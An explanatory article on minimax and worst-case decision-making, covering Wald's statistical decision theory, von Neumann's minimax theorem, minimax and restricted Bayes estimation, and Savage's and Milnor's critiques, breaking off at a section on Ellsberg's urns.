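# Minimax and distributionally robust optimisation: from Wald's decision theory to worst-case training of neural networks

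## What does it mean to decide for the worst case?

Minimax decision-making means choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The same rule is called maximin when results are measured as payoffs instead of losses. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, built a general theory of statistics around the rule between 1939 and 1950. Optimisation researchers later applied it to planning and engineering problems whose data they knew only roughly. Others treated the probability distribution itself as uncertain, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Machine-learning researchers now train neural networks on objectives of the same form.

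The rule is attractive because it guarantees that the expected loss stays below a known figure, whatever turns out to be true. The guarantee usually means worse results in ordinary circumstances, and much of the work in this field concerns how much worse they are and whether this can be avoided.

### The parts of a decision problem

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, illustrated the theory with an inspector who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods. The *state* is the unknown proportion *p* of defective units, and the *actions* are accepting and rejecting. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a given action is in a given state. The lot is worth accepting if *p* is no higher than some threshold *p*₀. The loss is proportional to *p* − *p*₀ for accepting a worse lot, proportional to *p*₀ − *p* for rejecting a better one, and zero for a correct decision.

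Checking every unit would settle the matter but is too expensive, so the inspector draws a random sample and follows a decision rule, such as "accept if at most two of the fifty sampled units are defective". The same rule applied twice to the same lot may lead to different actions, because the samples differ. What one can compute is the *risk*, the expected loss of the rule in a given state. Writing *s* for the state, δ for the rule, *X* for the sample and *L* for the loss,

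$$R(s,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,L(s,\delta(X))\,].$$

Wald also added the expected cost of making the observations to the risk. A rule has one risk for each possible state, so comparing two rules means comparing two curves of risk.

Sometimes one decision rule is clearly better than another. Suppose a statistician has nine observations from a normal distribution with known spread and wants to say whether its mean is below zero. One rule uses the average of the observations and another uses their median. Wald showed that the two have equal risk when the true mean is so close to zero that neither answer counts as an error, and that the average has lower risk everywhere else. He called a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. But the risk curves of two admissible rules typically cross, with each rule doing better in some states, so choosing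 between them requires deciding which states matter more.

A *Bayes rule* minimises the average risk $\sum_s \pi(s)R(s,\delta)$ under a prior π, a probability distribution over the states. A *minimax rule* minimises the largest risk, $\max_s R(s,\delta)$, regardless of how probable each state is. Wald thought the minimax rule reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it, which he believed was true of many statistical problems. The two ideas are connected by the *least favourable prior*, the prior that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

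### A worked example

Take two states and two actions, with no data to observe. The last column gives the larger of the two losses in each row.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Action B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A with probability ¼, B with probability ¾ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who must choose a single action and wants the smallest worst-case loss picks B, which loses at most 4. Choosing between A and B with a suitably biased coin gives a lower worst-case expected loss. If the coin selects A with probability *p*, the expected loss is 4(1 − *p*) in state 1 and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* in state 2. Raising *p* lowers the expected loss in state 1 and raises it in state 2, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at *p* = ¼, where both are 3. The guarantee applies only to the expected loss, since in state 2 the coin may still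 select A and the loss will be 6.

Suppose now that state 1 in the same table has probability *q*, and that the decision-maker knows *q*. Action A then loses 6(1 − *q*) on average and B loses 2 + 2*q*. The decision-maker takes whichever is lower, and the lower of the two is highest at *q* = ½, which is therefore the least favourable prior. Under it, A, B and every mixture of them lose 3 on average, so knowing *q* doesn't help the decision-maker choose between them.

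Both calculations give 3, and Wald's test for a minimax rule uses this agreement. If a rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and its largest risk is no greater than its average risk under that prior, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. The rule is minimax because any other rule's largest risk is at least its average risk under the prior, which is at least the Bayes rule's average risk. In the example, the one-quarter mixture passes the test because its largest risk and its average risk under the even prior are both 3.

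The minimax guarantee can mean a higher average loss. Suppose that state 1 in fact has probability 0.9. Action A alone then has an average loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, while the mixture still averages 3, which is 2.4 more. (Action B, the best single action by the worst-case standard, would average 3.8.) In return, the mixture halves the expected loss in state 2, from 6 to 3. The extra loss, compared with the best action for the real frequencies, depends on how far those frequencies lie from the least favourable prior. It is zero if the two states are equally likely, 3 if state 1 is certain, and only 1 if state 2 is certain, because B would then have lost 2.

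### Von Neumann's minimax theorem

The agreement between the two calculations is an instance of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved for games. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), set out to treat anything from roulette to chess. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces how he simplified these games. He defined a strategy as a complete plan, fixed in advance, for every situation that a player might meet. Each player then only has to choose a strategy, without knowing what the others have chosen. Von Neumann also replaced the outcomes of dice and shuffled cards by their expected values. A game between two players whose gains and losses cancel out (a zero-sum game) then reduces to a table of numbers like the one above. One player picks a row and wants the entry to be small,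 while the other picks a column and wants it to be large.

Let each player randomise, the row player with probabilities δ over actions and the column player with probabilities π over states, and write *L*(π, δ) for the expected loss. The theorem states that whenever both lists of options are finite,

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\delta}\,L(\pi,\delta) \;=\; \min_{\delta}\,\max_{\pi}\,L(\pi,\delta).$$

On the left side of the equality, the column player openly commits to π and the row player responds, while on the right the row player commits first. The left side cannot exceed the right, because responding is never worse than committing first. It is harder to prove that the two sides are equal, which means that responding gives no advantage.

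The gap between the two orders of play disappears only because the players may randomise. Without randomisation in the example, a column player who must announce a state first does best with state 2, and the row player responds with B, for a loss of 2. A row player who must announce an action first does best with B, and the column player responds with state 1, for a loss of 4. Randomising helps because an opponent can exploit a known action, but knowing the odds does not reveal which action will be drawn. Geometrically, mixing adds the points between A and B, including the one where the expected losses in the two states are equal. When both players can randomise, both orders of play give an expected loss of 3. Neither player then gains by discovering the other's odds, and Wald took this stability as a reason to regard minimax strategies as good ones.

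The equality can also fail when both players have infinitely many strategies. In Wald's counterexample, two players each name a positive integer, and the player with the higher number wins one unit from the other. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the integers, an opponent who knows them can name a number that almost certainly exceeds the one drawn. Whichever player commits first therefore loses nearly a full unit, so the two sides of the equation are −1 and +1. This was a problem for statistics, where an unknown mean can take infinitely many values. Much of the mathematics in Wald's book gives conditions under which the equality holds. One sufficient condition is that, for any desired accuracy, some finite list of strategies approximates all of a player's strategies.

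### Wald's game against Nature

Before 1939 statisticians had two largely separate theories, one for estimating unknown quantities and one for testing hypotheses, with R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson as the leading figures. Wald (1939) treated both as the same problem with different actions and losses. A test has two actions, accept and reject. If every error has a loss of 1, the risk is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis or of accepting a false one, depending on the state. Neyman and Pearson had already studied these two error rates. In estimation the actions are the possible values of the unknown quantity. If the loss is the squared error, the risk of an estimator that is right on average is its variance, which many statisticians were already trying to minimise. One of the solutions Wald considered in 1939 was the rule that minimises the maximum risk.

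By his own account, Wald recognised the link to games in 1945, the year in which Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, extended the 1939 results. Wald (1949), a paper also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, then proved that minimax rules exist under much weaker conditions. His 1947 and 1949 papers also let the decision rule determine when to stop taking observations, and the 1950 book added the choice of which observations to take. The book also laid out the correspondence with games term by term. Nature, the first player, chooses the true distribution of the data, and the experimenter, the second player, chooses a decision rule. The risk is the second player's loss and the first player's gain. A prior is a randomised strategy for Nature, and the least favourable prior is Nature's minimax strategy.

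Wald acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect. "We can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, he wrote, though he thought it perhaps not unreasonable for an experimenter who does not know Nature's choice to behave as if it did. Later critics of the minimax rule challenged this step. Without relying on it, Wald also showed that, under very general conditions, any rule that is neither a Bayes rule nor a limiting case of one can be replaced by a uniformly better rule of one of those two kinds. A statistician with no interest in worst cases can therefore still use the theory to narrow the search to Bayes rules and their limiting cases.

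Historians disagree about how much of this Wald owed to von Neumann. Harold Freeman, who had studied under Wald, reports in his entry *Abraham Wald* in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008) that opinions differ on whether the principle of minimising the maximum risk depended on von Neumann's 1928 paper. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, holds that the main ideas were already present in 1939, though not always under their later names, and that the 1944 book on games by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern influenced only the theory's final shape.

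Wald had opportunities to learn of the earlier work. He had been a consultant at the Vienna business-cycle institute that Morgenstern headed. The bibliography in *John von Neumann's work in the theory of games and mathematical economics* (Kuhn and Tucker, 1958) also lists papers by both men in the proceedings of the same Vienna colloquium, Wald's in 1935 and 1936 and von Neumann's in 1937. These opportunities are only weak evidence that Wald borrowed the idea. One can define the rule with the smallest maximum risk without any theorem about games. Such a theorem matters for proving that this rule is also a Bayes rule against a least favourable prior. Wald clearly drew on von Neumann for that part of the theory, since his book presents its second chapter as a generalisation of von Neumann's results.

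### From one distribution to a set of them

Most machine learning minimises an average. To train a model with adjustable parameters *w* on examples *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, the standard method is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training examples:

$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,z_i).$$

A model is usually judged by its average accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. This measure and the average training loss, which empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises, both weight every example equally, so rare kinds of example have little effect on either. A classifier with 95 per cent average accuracy can misclassify every member of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the data. In Wald's terms, ERM is meant to keep risk low in one state, the distribution that produced the training examples, and gives no guarantee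 for any other.

Worst-case methods put a maximum inside the minimum. They share the template

$$\min_{\delta\,\in\,\mathcal{D}}\;\max_{s\,\in\,\mathcal{S}}\;R(s,\delta),$$

in which $\mathcal{D}$ holds the available decisions and $\mathcal{S}$ holds whatever Nature may choose. In Wald's statistics Nature chooses a state. In robust optimisation it chooses the coefficients of a planning problem, such as prices or material strengths, from an uncertainty set that the modeller declares. In DRO it chooses a probability distribution. When the decision is a neural network, Nature may choose a slightly altered version of each input, or the group of examples on which the model does worst. In every case someone has to specify $\mathcal{S}$ before the calculation starts. The resulting guarantee covers what lies inside that set, and enlarging the set to cover more can only raise the worst-case risk or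 leave it unchanged.

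## What did the minimax rule cost in Wald's own field?

Within two years of Wald's 1950 book, statisticians could calculate how much average performance they gave up for a worst-case guarantee in some standard problems. The amount varied a good deal between problems, and in some cases the minimax rule discarded most of the useful information in the data. By 1952 there was also a method that gave up less average performance in return for a weaker guarantee.

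### Estimating a proportion

Return to Wald's inspector, who now has to estimate the proportion *p* of defective units instead of accepting or rejecting the lot. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. The inspector tests *n* units from a large lot and finds *X* defective ones. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion *X*/*n*, which is right on average, so its risk is simply its variance:

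$$R(p,\,X/n)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

This risk is zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 and reaches its maximum, 1/(4*n*), at *p* = ½. To lower the maximum, an estimate has to do better on lots that are about half defective.

Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, found explicit minimax estimates for a number of problems under squared error, and the proportion has become the textbook case. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the inspector acts as if the sample had contained *a* extra defective units and *a* extra good ones. The estimate becomes (*X* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*), which lies closer to ½ than the sample proportion does. It varies less from sample to sample but is biased, and its risk is the variance plus the square of the bias:

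$$R(p)=\frac{np(1-p)+a^2(1-2p)^2}{(n+2a)^2}=\frac{a^2+(n-4a^2)\,p(1-p)}{(n+2a)^2}.$$

If *a* = √*n*/2, the term containing *p* disappears and the risk is the same for every lot:

$$\delta(X)=\frac{X+\sqrt n/2}{n+\sqrt n},\qquad R(p,\delta)=\frac{1}{4(\sqrt n+1)^2}.$$

This estimate is also the Bayes rule for a beta prior with both parameters equal to √*n*/2, which puts most of its weight near ½. Because the estimate's risk is constant, it passes Wald's test, so it is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

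With 100 tested units, the minimax estimate is (*X* + 5)/110, and its risk is 1/(4 × 11²) = 1/484, or about 0.00207. The largest risk of the sample proportion is 1/400 = 0.0025, so the minimax estimate lowers the largest risk by 17 per cent. If all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is ½ − ⅓ = ⅙, and the sample proportion has an average risk of 1/600, or about 0.00167. The average risk of the minimax estimate is still 0.00207, which is 24 per cent higher.

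The extra risk is largest for lots with few defects, which are the ones an inspector usually hopes to see. At a defect rate of 5 per cent, the sample proportion has a risk of 0.000475, and the minimax estimate has more than four times as much. An inspector who found no defects in 100 units would have to report a defect rate of 5/110, or about 4.5 per cent. The minimax estimate has the lower risk only if *p* is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

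The minimax estimate's trade-off gets worse with more data. Hoff notes that the range of true proportions over which it has lower risk than the sample proportion narrows as *n* grows. With 10,000 tested units, that range is 0.43 to 0.57. The minimax estimate's worst-case risk is then only 2 per cent lower than the sample proportion's, and its average risk is 47 per cent higher. The risks are tiny by then, but as *n* grows further, the relative reduction in worst-case risk approaches zero and the relative increase in average risk approaches 50 per cent.

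These figures depend on the choice of loss. Suppose the inspector divides the squared error by *p*(1 − *p*), so that a given error matters more when defects are very rare or very common. The sample proportion then has a risk of 1/*n* for every *p* and is itself the minimax estimate, so following the minimax rule adds no risk compared with using the sample proportion.

The guarantee also holds when each unit gets a quality score anywhere between 0 and 1 and the inspector wants to estimate the average score in the lot. For a given average, scores vary most when every unit gets either 0 or 1, which is the case already solved. The same formula, with *X* now the total of the scores, is therefore minimax for all distributions on that interval, and its largest risk is still 1/(4(√*n* + 1)²).

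### A hundred decisions at once

The statistician Herbert Robbins published a more awkward example in 1951. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) describes it as a challenge to the then-new minimax theory. In the example, *n* unrelated quantities θ₁, …, θₙ each equal +1 or −1. For each one, the statistician sees a single observation *X*ᵢ, which is θᵢ plus standard normal noise, and has to guess the sign of θᵢ. The loss is the share of guesses that are wrong. Robbins called this kind of problem a compound decision.

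With only one quantity, the minimax rule is to guess the sign of the observation. The guess is wrong when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which has a probability of 15.87 per cent whether θ is +1 or −1. With many quantities, the minimax rule guesses each θᵢ from the sign of its own observation, *X*ᵢ, and ignores the other observations. This follows from Wald's test. If separate tosses of a fair coin determine the signs, the other observations are useless for guessing θᵢ, so the best guess is the sign of *X*ᵢ. This rule errs 15.87 per cent of the time against any pattern of signs, so it is minimax and the fair coins are least favourable.

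Nature need not be tossing fair coins, though, and someone with a hundred observations can check. Suppose that a share *p* of the quantities are +1. A statistician who knew *p* would make the fewest errors by guessing +1 whenever

$$X_i>\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The cut-off is zero if *p* = ½. If only a tenth of the quantities are +1, it rises to 1.10, because an observation slightly above zero is then more likely to come from a −1 with upward noise than from a +1. The statistician doesn't know *p* but can estimate it from the observations. Their average has expected value *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so adding one to the average and halving the result gives an estimate of *p*. The pooled rule puts this estimate into the formula for the cut-off, and assigns the same sign everywhere if the estimate falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

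The table gives the expected percentage of wrong guesses for *n* = 100, calculated from the normal distribution. Results for shares above 50 per cent mirror those for shares below.

| Share of +1s | Minimax rule | Best cut-off, *p* known | Pooled rule, *p* estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| 40% | 15.9 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| 30% | 15.9 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 15.9 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
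| 10% | 15.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The pooled rule does worse than the minimax rule only near an even split, where its error rate is a little over a third of a percentage point higher. If a tenth of the quantities are +1, it makes fewer than half as many errors as the minimax rule. The gap at an even split comes from errors in estimating *p* and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, to about 0.04 percentage points with a thousand quantities. Requiring the smallest possible maximum error rate therefore rules out a method that is almost as good in the worst case and far better in most others.

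Wald had recommended minimax rules for problems in which no prior exists or nobody knows it. Robbins's example weakens that argument for decisions that come in large batches. According to *On the Minimum Attainable Risk in Permutation Invariant Problems* (2021), his main insight was that when a rule applies the same function to every observation, its risk averaged over the *n* quantities is exactly its Bayes risk under a prior that matches their actual proportions. So *p* can be the proportion among the hundred quantities at hand, and need not be anyone's belief or a long-run frequency. A hundred observations are enough to estimate it fairly well.

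But the gain depends on counting every wrong guess equally. Take ten +1s and ninety −1s. With the cut-off at 1.10, the rule misreads 54 per cent of the +1s and 1.8 per cent of the −1s, which gives 5.4 + 1.6 = 7 errors. The minimax rule misreads 16 per cent of both, which gives 1.6 + 14.3 = 15.9 errors. The shifted cut-off makes far fewer errors in total, but it more than triples the error rate among the rare +1s. If the +1s were patients with a disease, the minimax rule might well be the better choice. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, raise this concern about all empirical Bayes methods, which descend from Robbins's idea and estimate the prior from the data. Such methods can do well overall and still "fail spectacularly" for particular individuals or subpopulations.

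### A ceiling on the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a rule for people who have some idea of the prior but don't fully trust it. The statistician first decides how far above the minimax risk the largest risk may go. Among the rules that respect this ceiling, the statistician then picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from past experience. Write $\bar R(\delta)$ for that average, $M(\delta)$ for the largest risk and *C* for the ceiling. A *restricted Bayes rule* solves

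$$\min_{\delta}\;\bar R(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\delta)\le C.$$

When *C* is at its lowest feasible value, only minimax rules qualify. If *C* is high enough, the ceiling has no effect and the solution is the ordinary Bayes rule for the guessed prior.

The inspector's problem illustrates what lies between. Suppose the guessed prior treats all values of *p* as equally likely, *n* = 100, and *a*, the number of imaginary units of each kind, runs from 0 to 5. By the risk formula above, the largest risk is 25/(100 + 2*a*)² and the average risk is (50 + *a*²)/(3(100 + 2*a*)²). The table shows both in thousandths. Its last column gives the rise in average risk per unit fall in the largest risk, compared with the row above.

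| Estimate | Largest risk | Average risk | Cost per unit of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*/100 | 2.500 | 1.667 | – |
| (*X* + 1)/102 | 2.403 | 1.634 | none |
| (*X* + 2)/104 | 2.311 | 1.664 | 0.33 |
| (*X* + 3)/106 | 2.225 | 1.750 | 1.00 |
| (*X* + 4)/108 | 2.143 | 1.886 | 1.66 |
| (*X* + 5)/110 | 2.066 | 2.066 | 2.33 |

The Bayes rule for this prior is (*X* + 1)/102, which has lower average risk and lower maximum risk than the sample proportion. Moving from it to (*X* + 2)/104 achieves 27 per cent of the available reduction in maximum risk, with 7 per cent of the total increase in average risk. In the last step, average risk rises seven times as much per unit of reduction in maximum risk as in the first. These estimates are easy to calculate but are not exactly the restricted Bayes rules, which by definition have an average risk no higher than theirs at the same ceiling on maximum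 risk.

### Why the last protection is the dearest

In general, each equal reduction in the ceiling on worst-case risk raises the lowest achievable average risk by at least as much as the reduction before it. Let *V*(*C*) be the lowest average risk that any rule can achieve under the ceiling *C*, and assume that some rule achieves it. The trade-off curve of *V* against *C* is convex and falls strictly until it reaches the Bayes rule.

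For convexity, take two ceilings *C*₁ and *C*₂ and the best rules under them, δ₁ and δ₂. Let the statistician toss a biased coin before looking at the data, and use δ₁ with probability λ and δ₂ otherwise. In every state the risk of this mixture is the same weighted average of the two original risks. So its average risk is λ*V*(*C*₁) + (1 − λ)*V*(*C*₂), and its largest risk is at most λ*C*₁ + (1 − λ)*C*₂. The best rule under that intermediate ceiling can only do as well or better, which gives

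$$V(\lambda C_1+(1-\lambda)C_2)\;\le\;\lambda V(C_1)+(1-\lambda)V(C_2).$$

The curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, which is what convexity means.

This step requires mixtures. In the earlier table of two actions, with state 1 at a probability of 0.9, A averages 0.6 with a worst case of 6, and B averages 3.8 with a worst case of 4. Under a ceiling of 5, someone who may not randomise has to choose B and accept an average of 3.8. A coin that selects A three times in four meets the same ceiling with an average of only 1.4. Without mixtures the trade-off curve is a step, and the first bit of protection costs as much as all of it. With them it is a straight line, on which every unit of protection costs 0.8. (Convexity allows this. The cost per unit cannot fall as protection increases, but it may stay the same.)

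Hodges and Lehmann showed in 1950 that estimation doesn't need randomisation when the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is. Instead of tossing a coin between two estimates, the statistician can report their weighted average, which has no higher risk in any state. This isn't possible when the choice is between accepting and rejecting, because there is no action halfway between them.

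To see that the curve falls strictly, let *C*\* be the lowest ceiling under which the best average risk equals that of the unrestricted Bayes rule. Take two ceilings *C*₁ < *C*₂ ≤ *C*\*. By the choice of *C*\*, *V*(*C*₁) is higher than *V*(*C*\*). Because the curve is convex, the point at *C*₂ lies on or below the straight line from the point at *C*₁ to the point at *C*\*. That line slopes downwards, so *V*(*C*₂) < *V*(*C*₁). Any tightening of the ceiling below *C*\* therefore raises the average risk. Convexity also means that a given reduction in the ceiling raises the average risk least near the Bayes rule, where the curve is flattest, and most near the minimax rule, where it is steepest.

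Convexity also gives a second way to find these rules. At any point strictly between the two ends, a straight line with some slope −*k* touches the curve and otherwise stays on or below it. If *C*₀ is the ceiling at that point, then *V*(*C*) + *kC* is smallest at *C* = *C*₀. The restricted Bayes rule for *C*₀ therefore minimises

$$\bar R(\delta)+k\,M(\delta)$$

over all rules. Conversely, a rule that minimises this sum for some positive *k* is a restricted Bayes rule for a ceiling equal to its own largest risk, since a rule with a lower average and no higher maximum would have a smaller sum. The number *k* is the exchange rate between the two kinds of risk. Dividing by 1 + *k* turns the sum into a weighted average, with weight 1 − ε on the average risk and ε = *k*/(1 + *k*) on the largest.

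The same weighted average arises if the statistician gives the guessed prior π a weight of only 1 − ε and lets an opponent choose any distribution *H* for the rest, because the opponent will put *H* on the states where the risk is largest. A restricted Bayes rule is therefore also a minimax rule against all priors of the form (1 − ε)π + ε*H*, as Koenker and Gu recount. Setting ε to 0 gives the Bayes rule, and setting it to 1 gives Wald's minimax rule.

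These averages are all calculated under the guessed prior. If the guess is wrong, some protection may also lower the real average. An inspector whose lots are all about half defective does better with the minimax estimate than with any other estimate in the table. The proof also doesn't establish how steep the curve is in a given problem. That is an empirical question, and the answer for neural networks is disputed.

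### The return of the restricted Bayes rule

Restricted Bayes rules were hard to compute. In 1985 the statistician James Berger called the optimal rule "usually extremely messy and difficult to work with". Koenker and Gu quote him but disagree, because modern convex optimisation software quickly finds the least favourable mixture of π and *H* for any starting prior. They use restricted Bayes rules to make empirical Bayes estimates safer.

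Their setting resembles Robbins's, except that each θᵢ can be any number and the loss is squared error. Using the raw observation as the estimate is minimax, with a risk of 1 at every θ. If the θᵢ come from a standard normal distribution, the Bayes rule halves every observation and has an average risk of only 0.5. But its risk at a particular θ is ¼ + θ²/4, which has no upper limit and reaches 4.25 at θ = 4. The restricted rule shrinks moderate observations in much the same way but pulls extreme ones in by only a limited amount. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris had proposed a simpler rule of this type in 1971. Statisticians often apply such methods to baseball batting averages, where this rule would leave an exceptional hitter's average mostly intact.

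Koenker and Gu simulated how much accuracy the restricted rules lose when they start from the true prior, so that their protection is never needed. For the normal prior and 1,000 quantities, the average squared error rose from 0.50 for the Bayes rule to 0.53 with ε = 0.05, 0.60 with ε = 0.2 and 0.68 with ε = 0.4. The error rose more when every θᵢ was either −2 or +2, a prior that lets the Bayes rule be very accurate, going from 0.27 to 0.31, 0.41 and 0.58 for the same values of ε. In this second case, the rule with ε = 0.2 has a maximum risk of about 1.67, while the Bayes rule's risk is unbounded. Estimating the prior from the data, as is necessary in practice, added at most about 0.01 to the restricted rules' errors at this sample size.

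Protecting against the worst case sometimes does not raise the average risk. If θ is known to lie between −1 and +1, and the guessed prior gives the two endpoints equal probability, the Bayes rule's risk is highest at those endpoints, where it is about 0.45. The rule is then already minimax, so adding a ceiling on the risk does not change it.

Economists have used the same device from the opposite end of the curve. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) considers how to combine an unbiased estimate with a more precise one whose bias is unknown, and suggests capping the worst-case risk when full adaptation to that bias would make this risk too large. It also cites a 1984 result by Peter Bickel for the extreme case in which the bias is either zero or unlimited. Starting from the unbiased estimate, a statistician can often greatly reduce the risk at zero bias by accepting a modest rise in the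 worst-case risk. One would expect this of a convex curve near its minimax end, where it is steepest. Choosing where to stop on the curve still takes judgement, and Koenker and Gu concede that choosing ε "remains a delicate issue".

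## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

Leonard Savage, a statistician sympathetic to Wald's work, thought the minimax rule too pessimistic when applied to losses. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), he proposed applying it instead to *regret*, the loss incurred minus the smallest loss attainable in the same state of the world. People then argued about whether any worst-case rule can be a principle of rational choice, or only a convenience for those who lack probabilities.

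### From loss to regret

Savage (1972, first published in 1954) explains the complaint in *The Foundations of Statistics* with a ladder that may be defective. The owner can replace it, for a loss of 1 unit, or use it, for a loss of 10 units if it is defective and a gain of 1 unit if it is sound. Replacing it has the lower worst-case loss. Now suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, but the test is fallible. An owner who relies on the test will sometimes use a defective ladder, so the expected loss if the ladder is defective is above 1. Under the minimax rule, the owner should therefore replace the ladder regardless of the test result, which Savage considered absurd.

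An owner who minimises the largest expected regret has a reason to look at the test. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, using a defective one has a regret of 9, and the correct actions have no regret. Without a test, the owner should use the ladder with probability 2/11, which gives a largest expected regret of about 1.64. Following a test that is right 95 per cent of the time lowers this to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45.

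In the earlier example with two actions, A loses 0 or 6 and B loses 4 or 2. The smallest attainable loss is 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, which gives these regrets:

| | Losses (state 1, state 2) | Regrets (state 1, state 2) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0, 6 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Action B | 4, 2 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| A with probability ¼ | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 3 |
| A with probability ½ | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2 |

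If the coin selects A with probability *p*, the expected regret is 4(1 − *p*) in state 1 and 4*p* in state 2, so the minimax-regret choice is an even mixture. The minimax-loss choice selects A with probability only 1/4, because the loss in state 2 includes 2 units that are unavoidable.

Minimax loss and minimax regret agree whenever a correct decision has zero loss. Savage noted that Wald regarded such problems as typical. They include the inspector's accept-or-reject problem and estimation under squared error. The minimax estimate of a proportion is therefore as awkward for minimax regret as for minimax loss, and Savage accepted it as a valid objection to his own regret rule.

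Using regret only partly fixes minimax's neglect of evidence. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) recounts Giovanni Parmigiani's 1992 argument that, with three or more states, one can construct experiments whose results a regret minimiser would ignore.

### Options that nobody chooses

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to regret for a different reason: adding an option can change the choice among the old ones. Suppose we add to A and B an action C that loses 12 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The smallest attainable loss in state 2 falls from 2 to 0, so the regrets of A and B now equal their losses. The minimax-regret choice changes from an even mixture of A and B to one that picks A with probability ¼ and B with probability ¾, even though C is never picked. Savage compared this to a customer who is about to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has goose, and asks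 for duck.

Savage conceded that a rule with this property cannot be said to select the best action, but replied that nobody had claimed it did. He added that the behaviour is less strange in a group. For example, a banquet committee that has almost settled on chicken might well compromise on duck once some members learn that they could have goose.

The mathematician John Milnor turned such complaints into a systematic comparison. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, followed by a published version in 1954, studied decision rules through the axioms that each one satisfies. Besides minimax loss and minimax regret, he considered a rule that treats all states as equally likely, and Leonid Hurwicz's rule, which ranks each action by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Four of the axioms separate them:

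| Property | Minimax loss | Minimax regret | Equal probabilities | Hurwicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the same amount to every loss in one state changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding an option leaves the ranking of the others alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Splitting one state into two identical ones changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A mixture of two equally good actions is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

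The ladder tests the first property. If an unavoidable fee of 6 is added in state 1, A loses 6 in both states, while B loses 10 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Minimax loss now selects A every time, although the fee does not affect whether A is better than B. The equal-probability rule violates the third property. It is indifferent between A and B in the original table, but prefers B if state 2 is described as two separate states.

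No rule has all four properties and also meets some milder requirements, such as a consistent ranking and no favouritism between states. Milnor's comparison therefore shows what supporters of each rule have to give up, but it cannot show that minimax is irrational, since every rival also fails at least one of these conditions.

### When the guarantee is cheap

Savage saw no prospect of a general defence of minimax, even when applied to regret. He imagined someone in the early 1950s being offered an even bet on whether American cars would abandon internal combustion engines by 1970. There are no frequency data for such an event. Under the minimax regret rule, that person would toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept, yet almost anyone would have thought it a good investment to bet that the engines would still be in use.

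Savage thought the minimax rule acceptable when the maximum regret it guarantees is small compared with what other serious options might lose. Suppose a friend with long experience recommends another action. One can answer that the minimax action, unlike the friend's, has a known and tolerable maximum regret. Savage believed he might give this answer even if his own probabilities favoured the friend's action, because he might not trust those probabilities enough to act on them. Such cases are common when observations are cheap, because observations can reduce the largest regret.

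Savage also reinterpreted the minimax rule as one for groups whose members want the same things but hold different probabilities, like a jury. The group chooses the action that minimises the largest expected regret of any member. In his example, Peter is certain that 55 per cent of an electorate voted for a proposal, Paul is certain that 55 per cent voted against it, and they must place one joint bet on the result. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each believes they have only about a 0.08 per cent chance of losing, compared with 50 per cent if they toss a coin. Savage nevertheless called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion carries the same weight however many members hold it. In his 1971 preface he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the older statistics.

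Savage's preferred alternative requires a prior, and Neyman argued in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (1962) that practical problems rarely supply one. Only one of his five examples did, through Mendel's laws, which imply that when a hybrid fertilises itself, an offspring showing the dominant trait has a one-third chance of being a pure dominant. For batches of manufactured goods, he thought that treating the number of defects as random did "some violence against common sense". He acknowledged that enough data can make the choice of prior unimportant, but many problems allow only a few observations. He considered it dogmatic to use a convenient prior when the problem didn't supply one.

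### Ellsberg's urns

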